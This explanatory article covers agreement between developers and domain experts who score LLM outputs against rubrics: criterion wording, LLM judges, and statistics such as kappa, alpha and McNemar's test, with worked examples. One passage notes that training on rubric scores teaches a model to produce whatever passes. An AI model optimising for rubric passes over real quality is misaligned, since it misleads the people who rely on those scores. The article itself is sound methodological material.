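# Agreement between AI developers and domain experts who score model outputs against a rubric

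## What a rubric criterion is and who applies it

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to grade essays, and teams that build applications on large language models (LLMs) now use them to grade the models' outputs. Two groups usually apply the criteria. Developers are the engineers, technical leads and technical product managers who build and change the system. Domain experts know the subject of the outputs, such as a physician for a health assistant or a lawyer for a contract tool. When a developer and an expert score the same output against the same criterion, they sometimes disagree, and the team then has to decide whether it can trust that criterion.

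The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which a rater can check independently of the others. Some outputs need no rubric, because a program can compare a sum with the right answer or run tests on a piece of code. Medical advice, legal summaries and lesson plans have many acceptable versions, so there is no single right answer to compare them with. A rater could still give each one a single overall mark, but according to the survey, such a mark comes without reasons and gives little help in finding the fault.

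### Vague and checkable criteria

In an invented example, a user who weighs 50 kg tells a health assistant about a fever and asks what to take. The assistant recommends rest, fluids and acetaminophen "as directed on the package".

Suppose a rubric criterion reads "gives good advice". An engineer may well pass a model's output because everything in it is sensible. A nurse may fail the same output because the user asked what to take and it doesn't say how much. The criterion is too vague to show that either is wrong. If it instead reads "states an acetaminophen dose for a user who weighs 50 kg", both look for a number, find none, and mark the criterion as not met.

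The dosage criterion is adapted from *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026), which contrasts a similar criterion with the general one "include all relevant clinical facts". A rater can apply the general criterion to any medical output, but only a rater who knows the relevant facts can apply it well. Whoever wrote the dosage criterion has already decided which fact matters. But that criterion is useless for the next user, so the experts' work grows with the number of cases. For example, by the survey's count, physicians wrote 48,562 yes/no criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations.

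Criteria vary in how specific they are to a query. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared LLMs that scored responses using five general headings (including accuracy, completeness and communication quality), using 37 criteria shared by many queries, and using criteria specific to one query.

### Two verdicts or five levels

The criteria so far allow two verdicts, met or not met. The usual alternative is a scale from 1 to 5, often called a Likert scale. Practitioners tend to prefer two verdicts. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who sell a course on evaluation, argue in hamel.dev's *AI Evals* that raters disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, says that when the developers tried to describe each level in words, five levels were too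 fine for even expert humans to score some criteria accurately.

A yes/no verdict loses partial credit. Husain and Shankar suggest splitting the criterion, so that instead of rating factual accuracy from 1 to 5, the scorer checks each of five expected facts. But splitting works less well on some tasks. Chen and colleagues' survey cites Zhang (2026), who found that where completeness matters most, LLMs did better when they scored the whole output against a detailed rubric than when they checked small items separately. Omissions are harder to see item by item. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), whose open-source framework *Autorubric* supports both kinds of scale, advise teams to measure agreement on each criterion rather than assume it from the scale.

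A yes/no criterion becomes ambiguous again when it joins two requirements with "and". If the criterion is "names the drug and gives the dose" and the output only names the drug, one rater may pass it for the half it got right while another fails it. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) splits such criteria into separate items. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps them whole, and its scoring prompt allows a pass only if the output satisfies every part.

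### What an LLM judge does with a criterion

A system can produce thousands of outputs overnight, faster than people can read them, so many teams give most of the scoring to an LLM judge, a language model that applies the criteria in place of a person. A script puts the user's question, the output and a criterion into a prompt, and the model returns a verdict, usually with a sentence or two of explanation.

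Autorubric makes a separate call to the model for each criterion, so that a good impression on one does not affect its verdict on the next, and it accepts "cannot assess" as a verdict. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly recommends using one judge per dimension of quality and allowing it to answer "Unknown". The model's explanations are useful to anyone auditing the scores, but Rao and Callison-Burch caution that they may be after-the-fact rationalisations.

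The judge has only the prompt and what it learned in training. In the Arabic benchmark, it had only the rubric text and the response to work from, and its verdicts differed systematically from the experts' on criteria that left a cultural standard implicit. A human expert fills that sort of gap from experience, often without noticing it.

### Who does what

*MultEval* (Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two human roles by their responsibilities. Developers build and modify the system, including its prompts and the evaluation tooling. Experts contribute knowledge of the task and typically define, interpret and assess the criteria. Some people do both jobs.

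Published guidance divides the work in a fairly standard way. Developers and experts agree on what a good output looks like, and developers draft the criteria and build the scripts that run them. Experts then score a small sample of outputs. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* suggests 30 to 50, with a written reason for each verdict, and suggests that the experts write the rubric too. Developers adjust the LLM judge's prompt until its verdicts match the experts', and the judge then does the large-scale scoring. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) adds that an expert should regularly audit the judge. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND publication, Dev, Paskov and colleagues recommend that LLM judges replace or supplement nonexpert human graders in large evaluations.

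This is all advice, some of it from companies that sell models, so it is weak evidence of what teams do. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) followed a teaching-chatbot team that combined expert input, developer judgment and an LLM judge's scores.

### Where two people's readings part

A developer and an expert can disagree before either has seen an output, when one of them writes the criterion. An expert's standard for good advice does not fit in one line, so whoever writes the criterion chooses which parts to keep. If a developer keeps "states a dose" and drops "asks about other medicines", even a careful scorer who follows the criterion will not check whether the output asks about other medicines.

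Even experts can interpret the same criterion differently. Chrome for Developers gives the example of two designers scoring whether something is "playful". One takes the word to mean creative language, and the other thinks it means bright colours.

Sometimes raters interpret a criterion the same way but score it differently because they know different facts. Suppose the user with the fever also mentioned taking a cold remedy that contains acetaminophen, and the assistant gives the usual acetaminophen dose for 50 kg without mentioning the remedy. An engineer and a pharmacist may agree on what "the dosing advice is safe" means, but the engineer passes the output and the pharmacist fails it because only the pharmacist knows what is in the remedy.

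Raters who agree on every verdict can still disagree about what the verdicts add up to. Many rubrics attach a weight to each criterion, with negative weights for faults. In Rao and Callison-Burch's scheme, the score for a set of yes/no criteria is normally

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria the output meets) / (sum of the positive weights in the rubric),

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Take an output that states the dose (weight 3), keeps a friendly tone (weight 1) and recommends an unnecessary antibiotic (weight −2). It scores (3 + 1 − 2) / 4 = 0.5. A physician who would put the antibiotic at −4 arrives at 0 from the same three verdicts.

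Drawing on a theory of consensus building, Chiang and colleagues similarly sort disagreements into differences of meaning, mental model (how a person expects the criterion to operate), information, goals and taste. The sorting is worth attempting because the remedies differ. Rewording the criterion can settle a difference of meaning, but a difference of information requires someone who has the information to score the output or add the missing fact to the criterion. In practice, the types are hard to tell apart. When two of the researchers independently classified 40 machine-written proposals for changing criteria, they agreed moderately on meaning and goals, but only about as often as chance would predict on mental model, information and taste.

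### Agreeing and being right

If a second engineer scored the cold remedy output instead of the pharmacist, both engineers would pass it. The disagreement would be gone, but the user could still take a double dose. The engineers would probably agree on fifty more outputs like it.

The engineers' scores are reliable but not valid as a measure of safety. Following *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), scores are reliable if they stay consistent across things that should not affect them, such as which rater gives them, and valid if they support the interpretation and use that people make of them. Validity therefore depends on what the team takes the score to mean, so the engineers' score is valid as a record that two engineers saw no obvious problem. Measurement theorists also distinguish kinds of validity, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*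 (2025) lists several for LLM judges. The engineers' score has face validity, meaning it looks plausible, but lacks content validity, because it leaves out a relevant part of what "safe" covers.

LLM judges can fail in the same way, giving consistent verdicts that don't change when they should. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims and had seven judges decide whether each claim overreached its evidence. With the judges set to comparable levels of consistency, verdicts stayed the same 94.5 percent of the time after edits that should have made no difference, but changed only 31.9 percent of the time after edits that should have changed them.

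In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) describes an experiment in which several AI agents planned a trip together and one was given the wrong destination. An LLM judge found many more hallucinations when the agents could read each other's messages, and Rodrigues concluded that the error was spreading, a claim later withdrawn. The judge had been told to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so it also flagged agents that were reporting a teammate's mistake. Three judges from different vendors later relabelled the saved outputs. They reproduced the increase when they counted every mention of a wrong value, but found an effect indistinguishable from zero when they counted only values that an agent put forward as its own. Adding more judges with the original instructions would only have made the wrong conclusion look better supported.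 People have yet to check the new labels, so the corrected figure also relies on LLM judges.

### Why developers and experts in particular

Anthropic describes a good evaluation task as one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. That is a sensible test of the wording, but the scorer is often not an expert. Expert time is expensive, and many of the developers Chiang and colleagues interviewed wanted to get the system into a satisfactory state before involving experts. Until then, developers do any human scoring.

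For many faults, having a developer score in an expert's place does no harm. Husain and Shankar's hamel.dev guide describes problems that an outsider can spot in a specialised product, such as a chatbot that loses track of the conversation when a user sends several short texts in a row, or one that never asks a follow-up question when a request is plainly vague. The same guide warns that labels from general developers without domain expertise are often superficial or incorrect. A team can only find out which criteria a developer can score in an expert's place by having both score the same outputs.

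The answer matters because teams act on the scores. OpenAI describes businesses using evaluations to find errors, refine prompts and help decide when a system is ready to launch. Szymanski and colleagues mention decisions about retraining. Some language model developers also use rubric scores directly as the reward in training, so the model learns to produce whatever passes.

Skalnes and colleagues give a rough idea of what can go wrong there, although they studied rubrics written by LLMs, not by developers. They had a model edit its medical answers to pass the LLM-written criteria, then scored the edited answers against expert criteria for the same questions. Scores on the expert criteria did not improve when the rubrics came from Qwen3.8-27B, and rose slightly when they came from Opus-5. Edits meant to fail the LLM-written criteria lowered the scores on the expert criteria substantially.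 A rubric that falls short of the experts' own may therefore be good enough to detect a system getting worse, but a poor target for improving it.

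## How agreement is calculated and when a criterion counts as usable

Once a developer and an expert have scored the same outputs separately, the team can compare their verdicts. In an invented example, an engineer and a physician each score 100 outputs of a health assistant against the criterion "the dosing advice is safe":

| | Physician passes | Physician fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
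| Engineer passes | 70 | 18 | 88 |
| Engineer fails | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the two verdicts match, here (70 + 10) / 100 = 0.80. Both raters pass most outputs, so their verdicts would often match even if the engineer hadn't read the outputs. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* warns that percentage agreement can mislead for this reason.

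### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the raw agreement. Pe is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept the same overall pass rate but ignored the content of the outputs. The engineer passes 88 percent and the physician 72 percent, so by chance they would both pass 0.88 × 0.72 = 0.6336 of the outputs and both fail 0.12 × 0.28 = 0.0336. Pe is the sum of the two, about 0.667, and

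kappa = (0.80 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667) = 0.40.

Chance alone would have taken the raters to 67 percent. Of the remaining 33 percentage points, they covered 13.

*Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistics for diagnosis, lists three conditions for the calculation: the cases are independent of one another, the categories don't overlap, and the raters work independently. AI evaluations can easily lack independent cases. A hundred outputs that answer ten questions, each reworded ten times, provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated outputs. Raters no longer work independently when the developer sees the expert's comments before scoring. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar who has written on agreement statistics since the 1960s, warns in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that agreement looks deceptively high when raters discuss how to interpret the instructions or settle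 doubtful cases by consensus. Teams should therefore calculate agreement from the scores raters gave before meeting to discuss them.

### Other definitions of chance

Several other coefficients exist for yes/no criteria. They all start from the same raw agreement and differ in how much of it they attribute to chance.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement in the example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | not considered | 0.80 |
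| Cohen's kappa | 0.667 | 0.40 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.680 | 0.38 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.678 | 0.38 |
| PABAK | 0.500 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.320 | 0.71 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters and requires the same number of verdicts on every output. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on each output, averaged over all outputs. Chance agreement is calculated from a single pass rate, pooled across all raters. The engineer and the physician gave 160 passes in 200 verdicts, so the pooled rate is 0.80 and chance agreement is 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, an older coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa, as Krippendorff (1992) points out in *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis*.

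Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreements:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, 0.20 in the example. De is the disagreement expected between two verdicts drawn at random, without replacement, from the pool of 200. Here De is 2 × 160 × 40 / (200 × 199) = 0.322, so alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.322 = 0.38. With two raters and a yes/no criterion, alpha is Scott's pi with a small correction for sample size. It is more useful in more complicated cases because it allows any number of raters, missing scores and several types of scale. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend it as the standard measure for these reasons.

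They also object that Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own pass rate, so a systematic difference between the two raters can raise kappa. In the example, the 20 disagreements split 18 to 2 and kappa is 0.399. With the same pooled pass rate, kappa would have been 0.375 if the disagreements had split 10 to 10, and 0.41 if the engineer had been the more lenient rater in all 20. Alpha is 0.38 in all three cases. The effect on kappa is small, but it favors an engineer who differs systematically from the physician, which is misleading for a team that wants to know whether the engineer can stand in for the physician.

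Alpha suits the question slightly better because it treats the raters as interchangeable, and the team wants to know whether they are. However, Krippendorff also asks for raters whose qualifications are common enough that others could freely replace them. One engineer and one physician don't meet that condition, so their alpha is weak evidence of how a different engineer would score.

Prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes chance agreement at one half when there are two possible verdicts, so raw agreement of 0.80 gives 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60. *Inter-examiner reliability study of physical examination procedures to assess the cervical spine*, a study of neck examinations, reports PABAK beside ordinary kappa and describes it as more robust because it adjusts for how common positive findings are. But PABAK is calculated from raw agreement alone, so it only rescales that figure.

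For yes/no criteria, PABAK equals an older coefficient, S. Hayes and Krippendorff criticise S because categories that nobody uses inflate it. If the team added a "cannot assess" option and neither rater ever chose it, chance agreement under S would drop from one half to one third, and a coefficient of 0.60 would rise to 0.70 without any verdict changing.

The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess only on some outputs. Gwet estimates the share open to guessing from the pooled pass rate. In the example, that share is 4 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.64, and half of those verdicts would match by luck, which gives 0.32. The share shrinks as the pass rate moves away from 50 percent, so AC1 treats a lopsided pass rate as evidence that the raters are not guessing much. That is reasonable if the system is good, but an engineer who passes nearly everything because only a physician would notice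 the faults also produces a lopsided pass rate.

The same 100 pairs of verdicts therefore give values from 0.38 to 0.71, depending on the coefficient. A team that chooses its coefficient after seeing the results can pick one that gives a more favorable value.

### Scales with more than two levels

On a scale from 1 to 5, a 3 against a 4 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, and the coefficients so far count them the same. Cohen introduced a weighted kappa for ordered scores in 1968, one of many later variants that Banerjee et al. (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, review. Each disagreement gets a penalty according to its size, and

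weighted kappa = 1 − (total observed penalty) / (total penalty expected by chance).

With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two scores, so a one-step disagreement on a five-level scale carries a sixteenth of the penalty of a four-step one. Using these weights makes sense only if the levels are in order and there is a reason for the chosen penalties.

Alpha can also treat scores as ordered, and this choice can change the result substantially for the same ratings. In Hayes and Krippendorff's worked example, five raters judged whether 40 newspaper articles made a political challenger look like a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Most disagreements were one step apart. Alpha was 0.76 with the four labels treated as ordered and 0.48 with them treated as unrelated categories.

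Agreement figures are hard to compare between criteria on different scales. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their framework on synthetic chatbot conversations, comparing an LLM judge's scores with reference labels. On factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, the judge matched 87 percent of the labels, with a plain kappa of 0.64. On naturalness, which has ordered levels, it matched at most 58 percent exactly, yet the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.72. Rao and Callison-Burch caution against reading such figures as a ranking of criterion types, which a team would be doing if it applied the same cut-off to plain and weighted kappas.

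For numerical scores, such as marks out of 100, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs, as opposed to differences between raters and noise. It assumes that the distances between scores mean something. It also comes in several versions, and two of the choices are easy to get wrong:

- The "consistency" version ignores a constant gap. If the physician always gives ten points fewer than the engineer, the consistency version is a perfect 1, while the "absolute agreement" version is lower.
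- The "average" version describes the mean of several raters' scores, which is steadier than any one rater's. A value of 0.60 for a single rater becomes 0.75 for the mean of two.

Choosing between the single-rater and average versions can change the label a result receives. *Bifactor exploratory structural equation modeling*, a meta-analysis whose two raters both coded the literature, uses the average version and cites bands that rate 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 as good and anything higher as excellent. Moving from 0.60 for a single rater to 0.75 for the average takes a result to the boundary between moderate and good. If a developer will score alone, the single-rater figure is the relevant one.

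### Which rater is more lenient

The engineer passed 18 outputs that the physician failed, while the physician passed only 2 that the engineer failed. This directional disagreement is the most important fact about the example, and the coefficients do not show it. If the engineer scored alone, the team would believe that 88 percent of outputs were safe, when the physician would say 72 percent. The engineer caught 10 of the 28 outputs that the physician failed.

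McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be luck. It sets aside the 80 outputs on which the raters agree and looks only at the 20 on which they don't. If neither rater were more lenient, each disagreement would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(18 − 2)² / (18 + 2) = 12.8,

and a fair coin would give a split of 18 to 2 or more extreme, in either direction, about 4 times in 10,000. The approximate 95 percent interval for the gap between the two pass rates runs from 8 to 24 percentage points.

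The test doesn't measure how much the raters agree overall. If the disagreements were split 10 to 10, the statistic would be zero, even though the raters would still disagree on a fifth of the outputs. The test also doesn't show which rater is right, since a strict physician may be applying a standard that isn't in the criterion.

McNemar's test needs independent verdicts, so a team should run it on one criterion at a time, with one verdict per output. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two versions of an LLM judge on 819 decisions about student chemistry answers and found that adding worked examples to the prompt corrected 54 decisions and made 32 correct ones wrong. That difference would be significant under a plain McNemar test (22² / 86 = 5.6), but they chose not to run one because several of the decisions concerned the same student's answer.

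Testing leniency separately from agreement is an old idea. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reanalysed the diagnoses of two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who had reviewed the same patient records. Among the 149 Winnipeg patients, the Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed 84 with certain multiple sclerosis and the New Orleans neurologist diagnosed 44. Landis and Koch first tested whether the two doctors used the categories equally often, found that they didn't, and only then calculated kappas. This order of analysis is at least as useful as the table of kappa labels that most people remember the paper for.

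### What 30 or 100 outputs can show

A kappa from a sample is an estimate. Its standard error is approximately

√(Po × (1 − Po) / n) / (1 − Pe),

where n is the number of outputs. For the example this is 0.04 / 0.333 = 0.12, and the approximate 95 percent interval for kappa runs from 0.16 to 0.63. With the same proportions and only 30 outputs, it runs from −0.03 to 0.83. That is close to no information: the raters could be doing no better than chance, or they could be in excellent agreement. Chrome for Developers' suggestion that experts score 30 to 50 outputs may be enough for finding badly worded criteria by reading the disagreements, but it is too few for deciding on a coefficient.

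Quadrupling the sample halves the interval's width, so with 400 outputs the interval would be about 0.28 to 0.52. McNemar's test also has less power in small samples. Thirty outputs with the same proportions would contain six disagreements. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split of 5 to 1 or more extreme would occur 22 percent of the time.

Rare verdicts make the problem worse. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, guidance from a company that makes software for analysing text, suggests as a rule of thumb that a sample be large enough for chance alone to produce five agreements on each category. If two raters each failed a fifth of the outputs at random, they would both fail about 4 in 100. A sample of 100 would therefore be slightly too small, and 125 outputs would meet the rule.

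Hayes and Krippendorff suggest a more direct way to use the uncertainty. They recalculated alpha on 10,000 random resamples of the newspaper data and counted how often it fell below a chosen minimum. This gave about a 1 percent chance that the true alpha was under 0.70 and a 95 percent chance that it was under 0.80. They also dismiss the test of whether agreement is better than chance, which most software prints by default, because agreement can be well above chance while the data are still too unreliable to use.

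### When nearly every output passes

Kappa depends heavily on how common passes are, which is known as the prevalence effect. When raw agreement is 0.80, kappa is 0.60 if each rater passes half the outputs but −0.11 if each passes 90 percent.

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, by Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), reports an extreme difference between percent agreement and kappa, though it compares experts with other experts rather than with developers. An LLM wrote conversations between patients and clinicians, each built around a recommendation from a medical guideline, and licensed clinicians scored a sample of 1,500 of them as 0, 0.5 or 1. Two groups of clinicians gave identical scores 97.05 percent of the time on whether a conversation included the recommendation, but kappa was −0.01.

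Both figures are correct. Nearly every conversation got a 1, and the two figures imply that chance agreement was about 97.1 percent. A made-up example with similar numbers shows how this can happen. Two raters score 1,000 conversations and each marks down 15, but they never mark down the same one. They agree on 97 percent of the conversations, yet kappa is −0.02, while AC1 is 0.97.

Tan and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the imbalance, and other scores in their study support that. The same clinicians also judged whether each conversation was free of anything clinically unreasonable. About 44 percent of those scores were 1 and 56 percent were 0.5, and kappa was 0.72. So these clinicians could apply a criterion consistently when the conversations differed on it. For inclusion, they saw too few faulty conversations to show whether they would agree about one.

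It seems too hasty to conclude that kappa is broken in such cases and switch to AC1 or raw agreement, as people sometimes do. If a team wants to know the overall failure rate, 97 percent agreement that nearly everything passes is a useful result. If it wants the criterion to catch individual failures, it needs evidence that raters fail the same outputs, and a kappa near zero suggests it has none. For yes/no criteria, the team can also calculate agreement separately for each verdict. In the 100-output example, agreement on passes is 2 × 70 / (88 + 72) = 0.88, while agreement on fails is 2 × 10 / (12 + 28) = 0.50. The team can also add outputs it suspects are faulty to the sample, as long as nobody treats the resulting pass rate or kappa as typical of everyday use.

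LLM judges produce the same pattern. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small language models decide whether medical answers suggested laboratory tests or a specialist. Almost all verdicts were "no". Llama and Qwen agreed on 96.22 percent of answers, nearly the same as Olmo and Qwen at 96.24 percent, but the first pair's kappa was 0.000 and the second's was 0.375. Kappa is exactly zero whenever one rater gives every answer the same verdict, and Llama probably did this or came very close. The models are much weaker than today's judges, but kappa is calculated the same way for any rater.

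Agreement coefficients such as alpha can be misleading or undefined when nearly all verdicts are the same. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges gave the same verdict on an answer in six languages. On whether the answer was a refusal, two judges had 99.89 percent overlap across languages but an alpha of 0.00. For another judge, whose verdict never varied, alpha was undefined because the expected disagreement it divides by was zero. The paper therefore reports raw agreement alongside alpha and counts a judge as consistent only where both are high.

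Another way to make agreement look higher is to leave out the hard cases. Tan and colleagues also compared their LLM judge with human raters, some of them clinicians and some postgraduate medical students, and report a kappa of 0.70 on whether a model's reply followed the guideline. The judge could only answer 0 or 1, so the calculation omits the replies that the humans scored 0.5, which were about 44 percent of the sample.

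### One figure for a whole rubric

Teams often report a single coefficient for the whole rubric, which can hide criteria that don't work. Suppose two raters who aren't paying attention score 100 outputs on two criteria. Each rater independently passes a random 90 percent of the outputs on the first criterion and a random 10 percent on the second. Kappa is zero for each criterion but 0.64 for the 200 pairs of verdicts pooled together, because both raters usually pass outputs on the first criterion and fail them on the second.

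A milder version of this happened at the drug company AstraZeneca. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) describes the evaluation of ChatInvent, an assistant that helps chemists design molecules and plan their synthesis. Five experts, all researchers in AI for chemistry, scored 30 outputs on four criteria with three levels each. The agreement figures are therefore between experts, although these experts are closer to developers than, say, a physician would be.

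Fleiss' kappa was 0.54 when pooled over the four criteria. It was 0.63 for Completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 for Relevancy, Structural Clarity and Scope Adherence, so the four values average roughly 0.3. Granqvist and colleagues explain that the pooled figure differs from this average because it also reflects differences between the criteria. They recommend reading the results criterion by criterion.

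The low agreement values have different causes. On Relevancy and Structural Clarity, the majority vote never gave the lowest score, so Granqvist and colleagues attribute the low values to the imbalance in scores rather than to the raters. On Scope Adherence, which covers whether the assistant keeps to its intended job and uses its abilities appropriately, the raters applied different standards. They labelled each of 30 outputs Below Target, On Target or Above Target, and the number marked Below Target ranged from 1 to 13 depending on the rater, even though all five had the same description of the criterion. Using a different agreement coefficient would not fix this.

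Granqvist and colleagues traced the disagreement to how raters interpreted the rubric, and called Scope Adherence the least reliable of the four criteria. They also noted that a weighted kappa doesn't suit this criterion, because Below Target and Above Target are opposite faults, not the two ends of a quality scale. They still kept the criterion for the main evaluation, but merged the two faults into a single fail. They chose an LLM judge for its agreement with the experts' majority vote, and it gave ChatInvent 84 percent on Scope Adherence over 70 further questions. That figure is hard to interpret because the more permissive raters dominated the majority vote, and the rater who marked 13 of 30 outputs Below Target would presumably have given a much lower one.

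On each of two criteria, the LLM judge's disagreements with the experts' majority all went in one direction. On Completeness, the judge was stricter all seven times. If stricter and more generous scores were equally likely, all seven would go the same way less than 2 percent of the time. On Structural Clarity, it was more generous all four times, which could be chance. In four of the seven Completeness cases, the judge withheld full marks because a table lacked a column that the instructions called for. In two of those four, the expert noted the missing column and still rated the output as complete. The judge was applying the criterion's wording, while the experts were asking whether a chemist could use the answer. A developer who applies a criterion literally could easily differ from an expert in the same way.

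### Where the cut-offs come from

The most popular way to judge whether a coefficient is high enough is the table in Landis and Koch's 1977 paper, which labels kappas from 0.00 to 0.20 as slight agreement, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate, up to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect. Landis and Koch introduced the labels to keep their wording consistent while discussing the two neurologists in their example. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for that one example. They did not study what goes wrong when someone relies on data with a kappa of 0.5.

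Later authors use the table even though they know its categories are arbitrary. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify broken shoulders, describes the categories as arbitrary but well recognised in orthopaedics. That is a fair reason to use the labels as shared vocabulary, but it doesn't justify a rule such as "keep every criterion above 0.60".

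Other sources use different cutoffs. *Medical Diagnostic Tests* uses a stricter scale, with 0.40 to 0.59 as weak agreement and 0.60 to 0.79 as moderate, so a kappa of 0.65 can be called substantial or moderate depending on the scale. Liu and colleagues take 0.60 as the industry standard for strong agreement and add that many texts argue for 0.80. The neck study cites a proposed minimum of 0.40 for clinical tests, because a less reliable test may still help with a decision. The kappa in the 100-output example is just under 0.40, and its interval extends above 0.60.

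Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. The textbook *Content Analysis* recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 and accepts values down to 0.667 only for tentative conclusions. By Krippendorff's account, these thresholds also began as one research group's working rule, the reporting policy of a study of television published in 1969, for which Krippendorff had written the first program to compute alpha. They are better justified than the Landis and Koch labels because the textbook ties the choice of a minimum to the consequences of a wrong conclusion, though few people who quote 0.80 estimate those consequences.

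A fixed minimum is also harder to meet when most outputs get the same verdict. For two raters and 100 outputs, an alpha of at least 0.80 allows up to 10 disagreements if half the verdicts are passes, 6 if 80 percent are, and 1 if 95 percent are. A criterion that the system almost always meets will therefore fail the check after two disagreements, even if its wording is clear.

Setting a minimum level of agreement is still useful. A team that writes down its minimum, coefficient and sample size before anyone scores can't talk itself into accepting a weak criterion later, and an arbitrary minimum prevents this nearly as well as a principled one. The minimum should depend on how the scores will be used. An engineer who is too lenient by the same amount on two versions of a system can still tell which is better, but shouldn't certify that 85 percent of outputs are safe.

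### Judging by the experts' own agreement

The main alternative to a fixed cut-off is to compare developer-expert agreement with the expert baseline, which is how much domain experts agree with one another on the same criterion. Developers cannot reasonably be expected to agree with experts more than experts agree with one another.

Comparing developers' agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with each other, instead of to a fixed cut-off, is fairer to developers on difficult criteria. If two physicians reach a kappa of 0.45 on whether an answer shows enough urgency, and an engineer reaches 0.43 with either of them, using a cut-off of 0.60 would wrongly blame the engineer for the low agreement. The comparison is also stricter on easy criteria. If physicians reach 0.85 with each other, an engineer who reaches 0.65 with them meets the Landis and Koch threshold for substantial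 agreement but is still plainly a worse rater than a physician. Because everyone scores the same outputs, the prevalence effect lowers both figures and has little effect on the comparison.

If experts agree little with each other, a developer can match their level of agreement even on an unusable criterion. On Scope Adherence, five experts had a Fleiss' kappa between 0.12 and 0.27. A developer who matched that would have shown only that they disagree with the experts about as much as the experts disagree with each other. A team can use the expert baseline to decide who is fit to apply a criterion, but it also needs a minimum level of agreement to decide whether the criterion is worth applying. It seems best to check the experts first. If their agreement is below the minimum, the criterion needs work before anyone tests a developer on it. If the experts meet the minimum but the developer agrees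 with them much less than they agree with each other, the developer shouldn't score that criterion alone.

Another objection to a baseline is its cost. It requires at least two experts to score the same outputs, and many teams struggle to get one. Having a single expert score some outputs twice is less expensive, but Krippendorff ranks this as weaker evidence than agreement between people, because an expert who misreads the criterion may misread it the same way twice. Repeat scoring is still useful, since someone who can't reproduce their own verdicts is unlikely to reproduce a colleague's. In the ChatInvent study, the experts rescored five questions and matched their own earlier scores 82 percent of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69.

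The choice of experts also affects the baseline. Krippendorff's warning about close acquaintances applies here because two physicians from the same clinic may share habits that a physician from elsewhere lacks. Their agreement would then be too high a standard for everyone else. Measured baselines vary widely between subjects and criteria, so borrowing one from a published study is risky.

A developer's agreement with a panel's majority vote can only be compared with an expert's agreement with a majority that excludes that expert. A majority vote smooths out individual slips, so almost any competent rater will agree with it better than with a single person. Granqvist and colleagues found that their LLM judge agreed with the experts' majority vote better than pairs of experts agreed with each other, and they warn against reading much into this result.

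With 100 outputs, each kappa in the example is also uncertain by about 0.24 either way, and the difference between two such kappas can be even more uncertain. A developer whose measured kappa is 0.1 below the baseline may really be level with it. Few teams will score the several hundred outputs needed to find out.

Finally, comparing coefficients can miss leniency altogether. Suppose a second physician scores the same 100 outputs, and the two physicians both pass 59, both fail 15, and disagree on the other 26, with 13 in each direction. Their kappa is 0.36, while the engineer's kappa with the first physician was 0.40. By the baseline, the engineer is a slightly better substitute, even though the second physician's pass rate is the same as the first's and the engineer's is 16 points higher.

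## What researchers saw inside development teams

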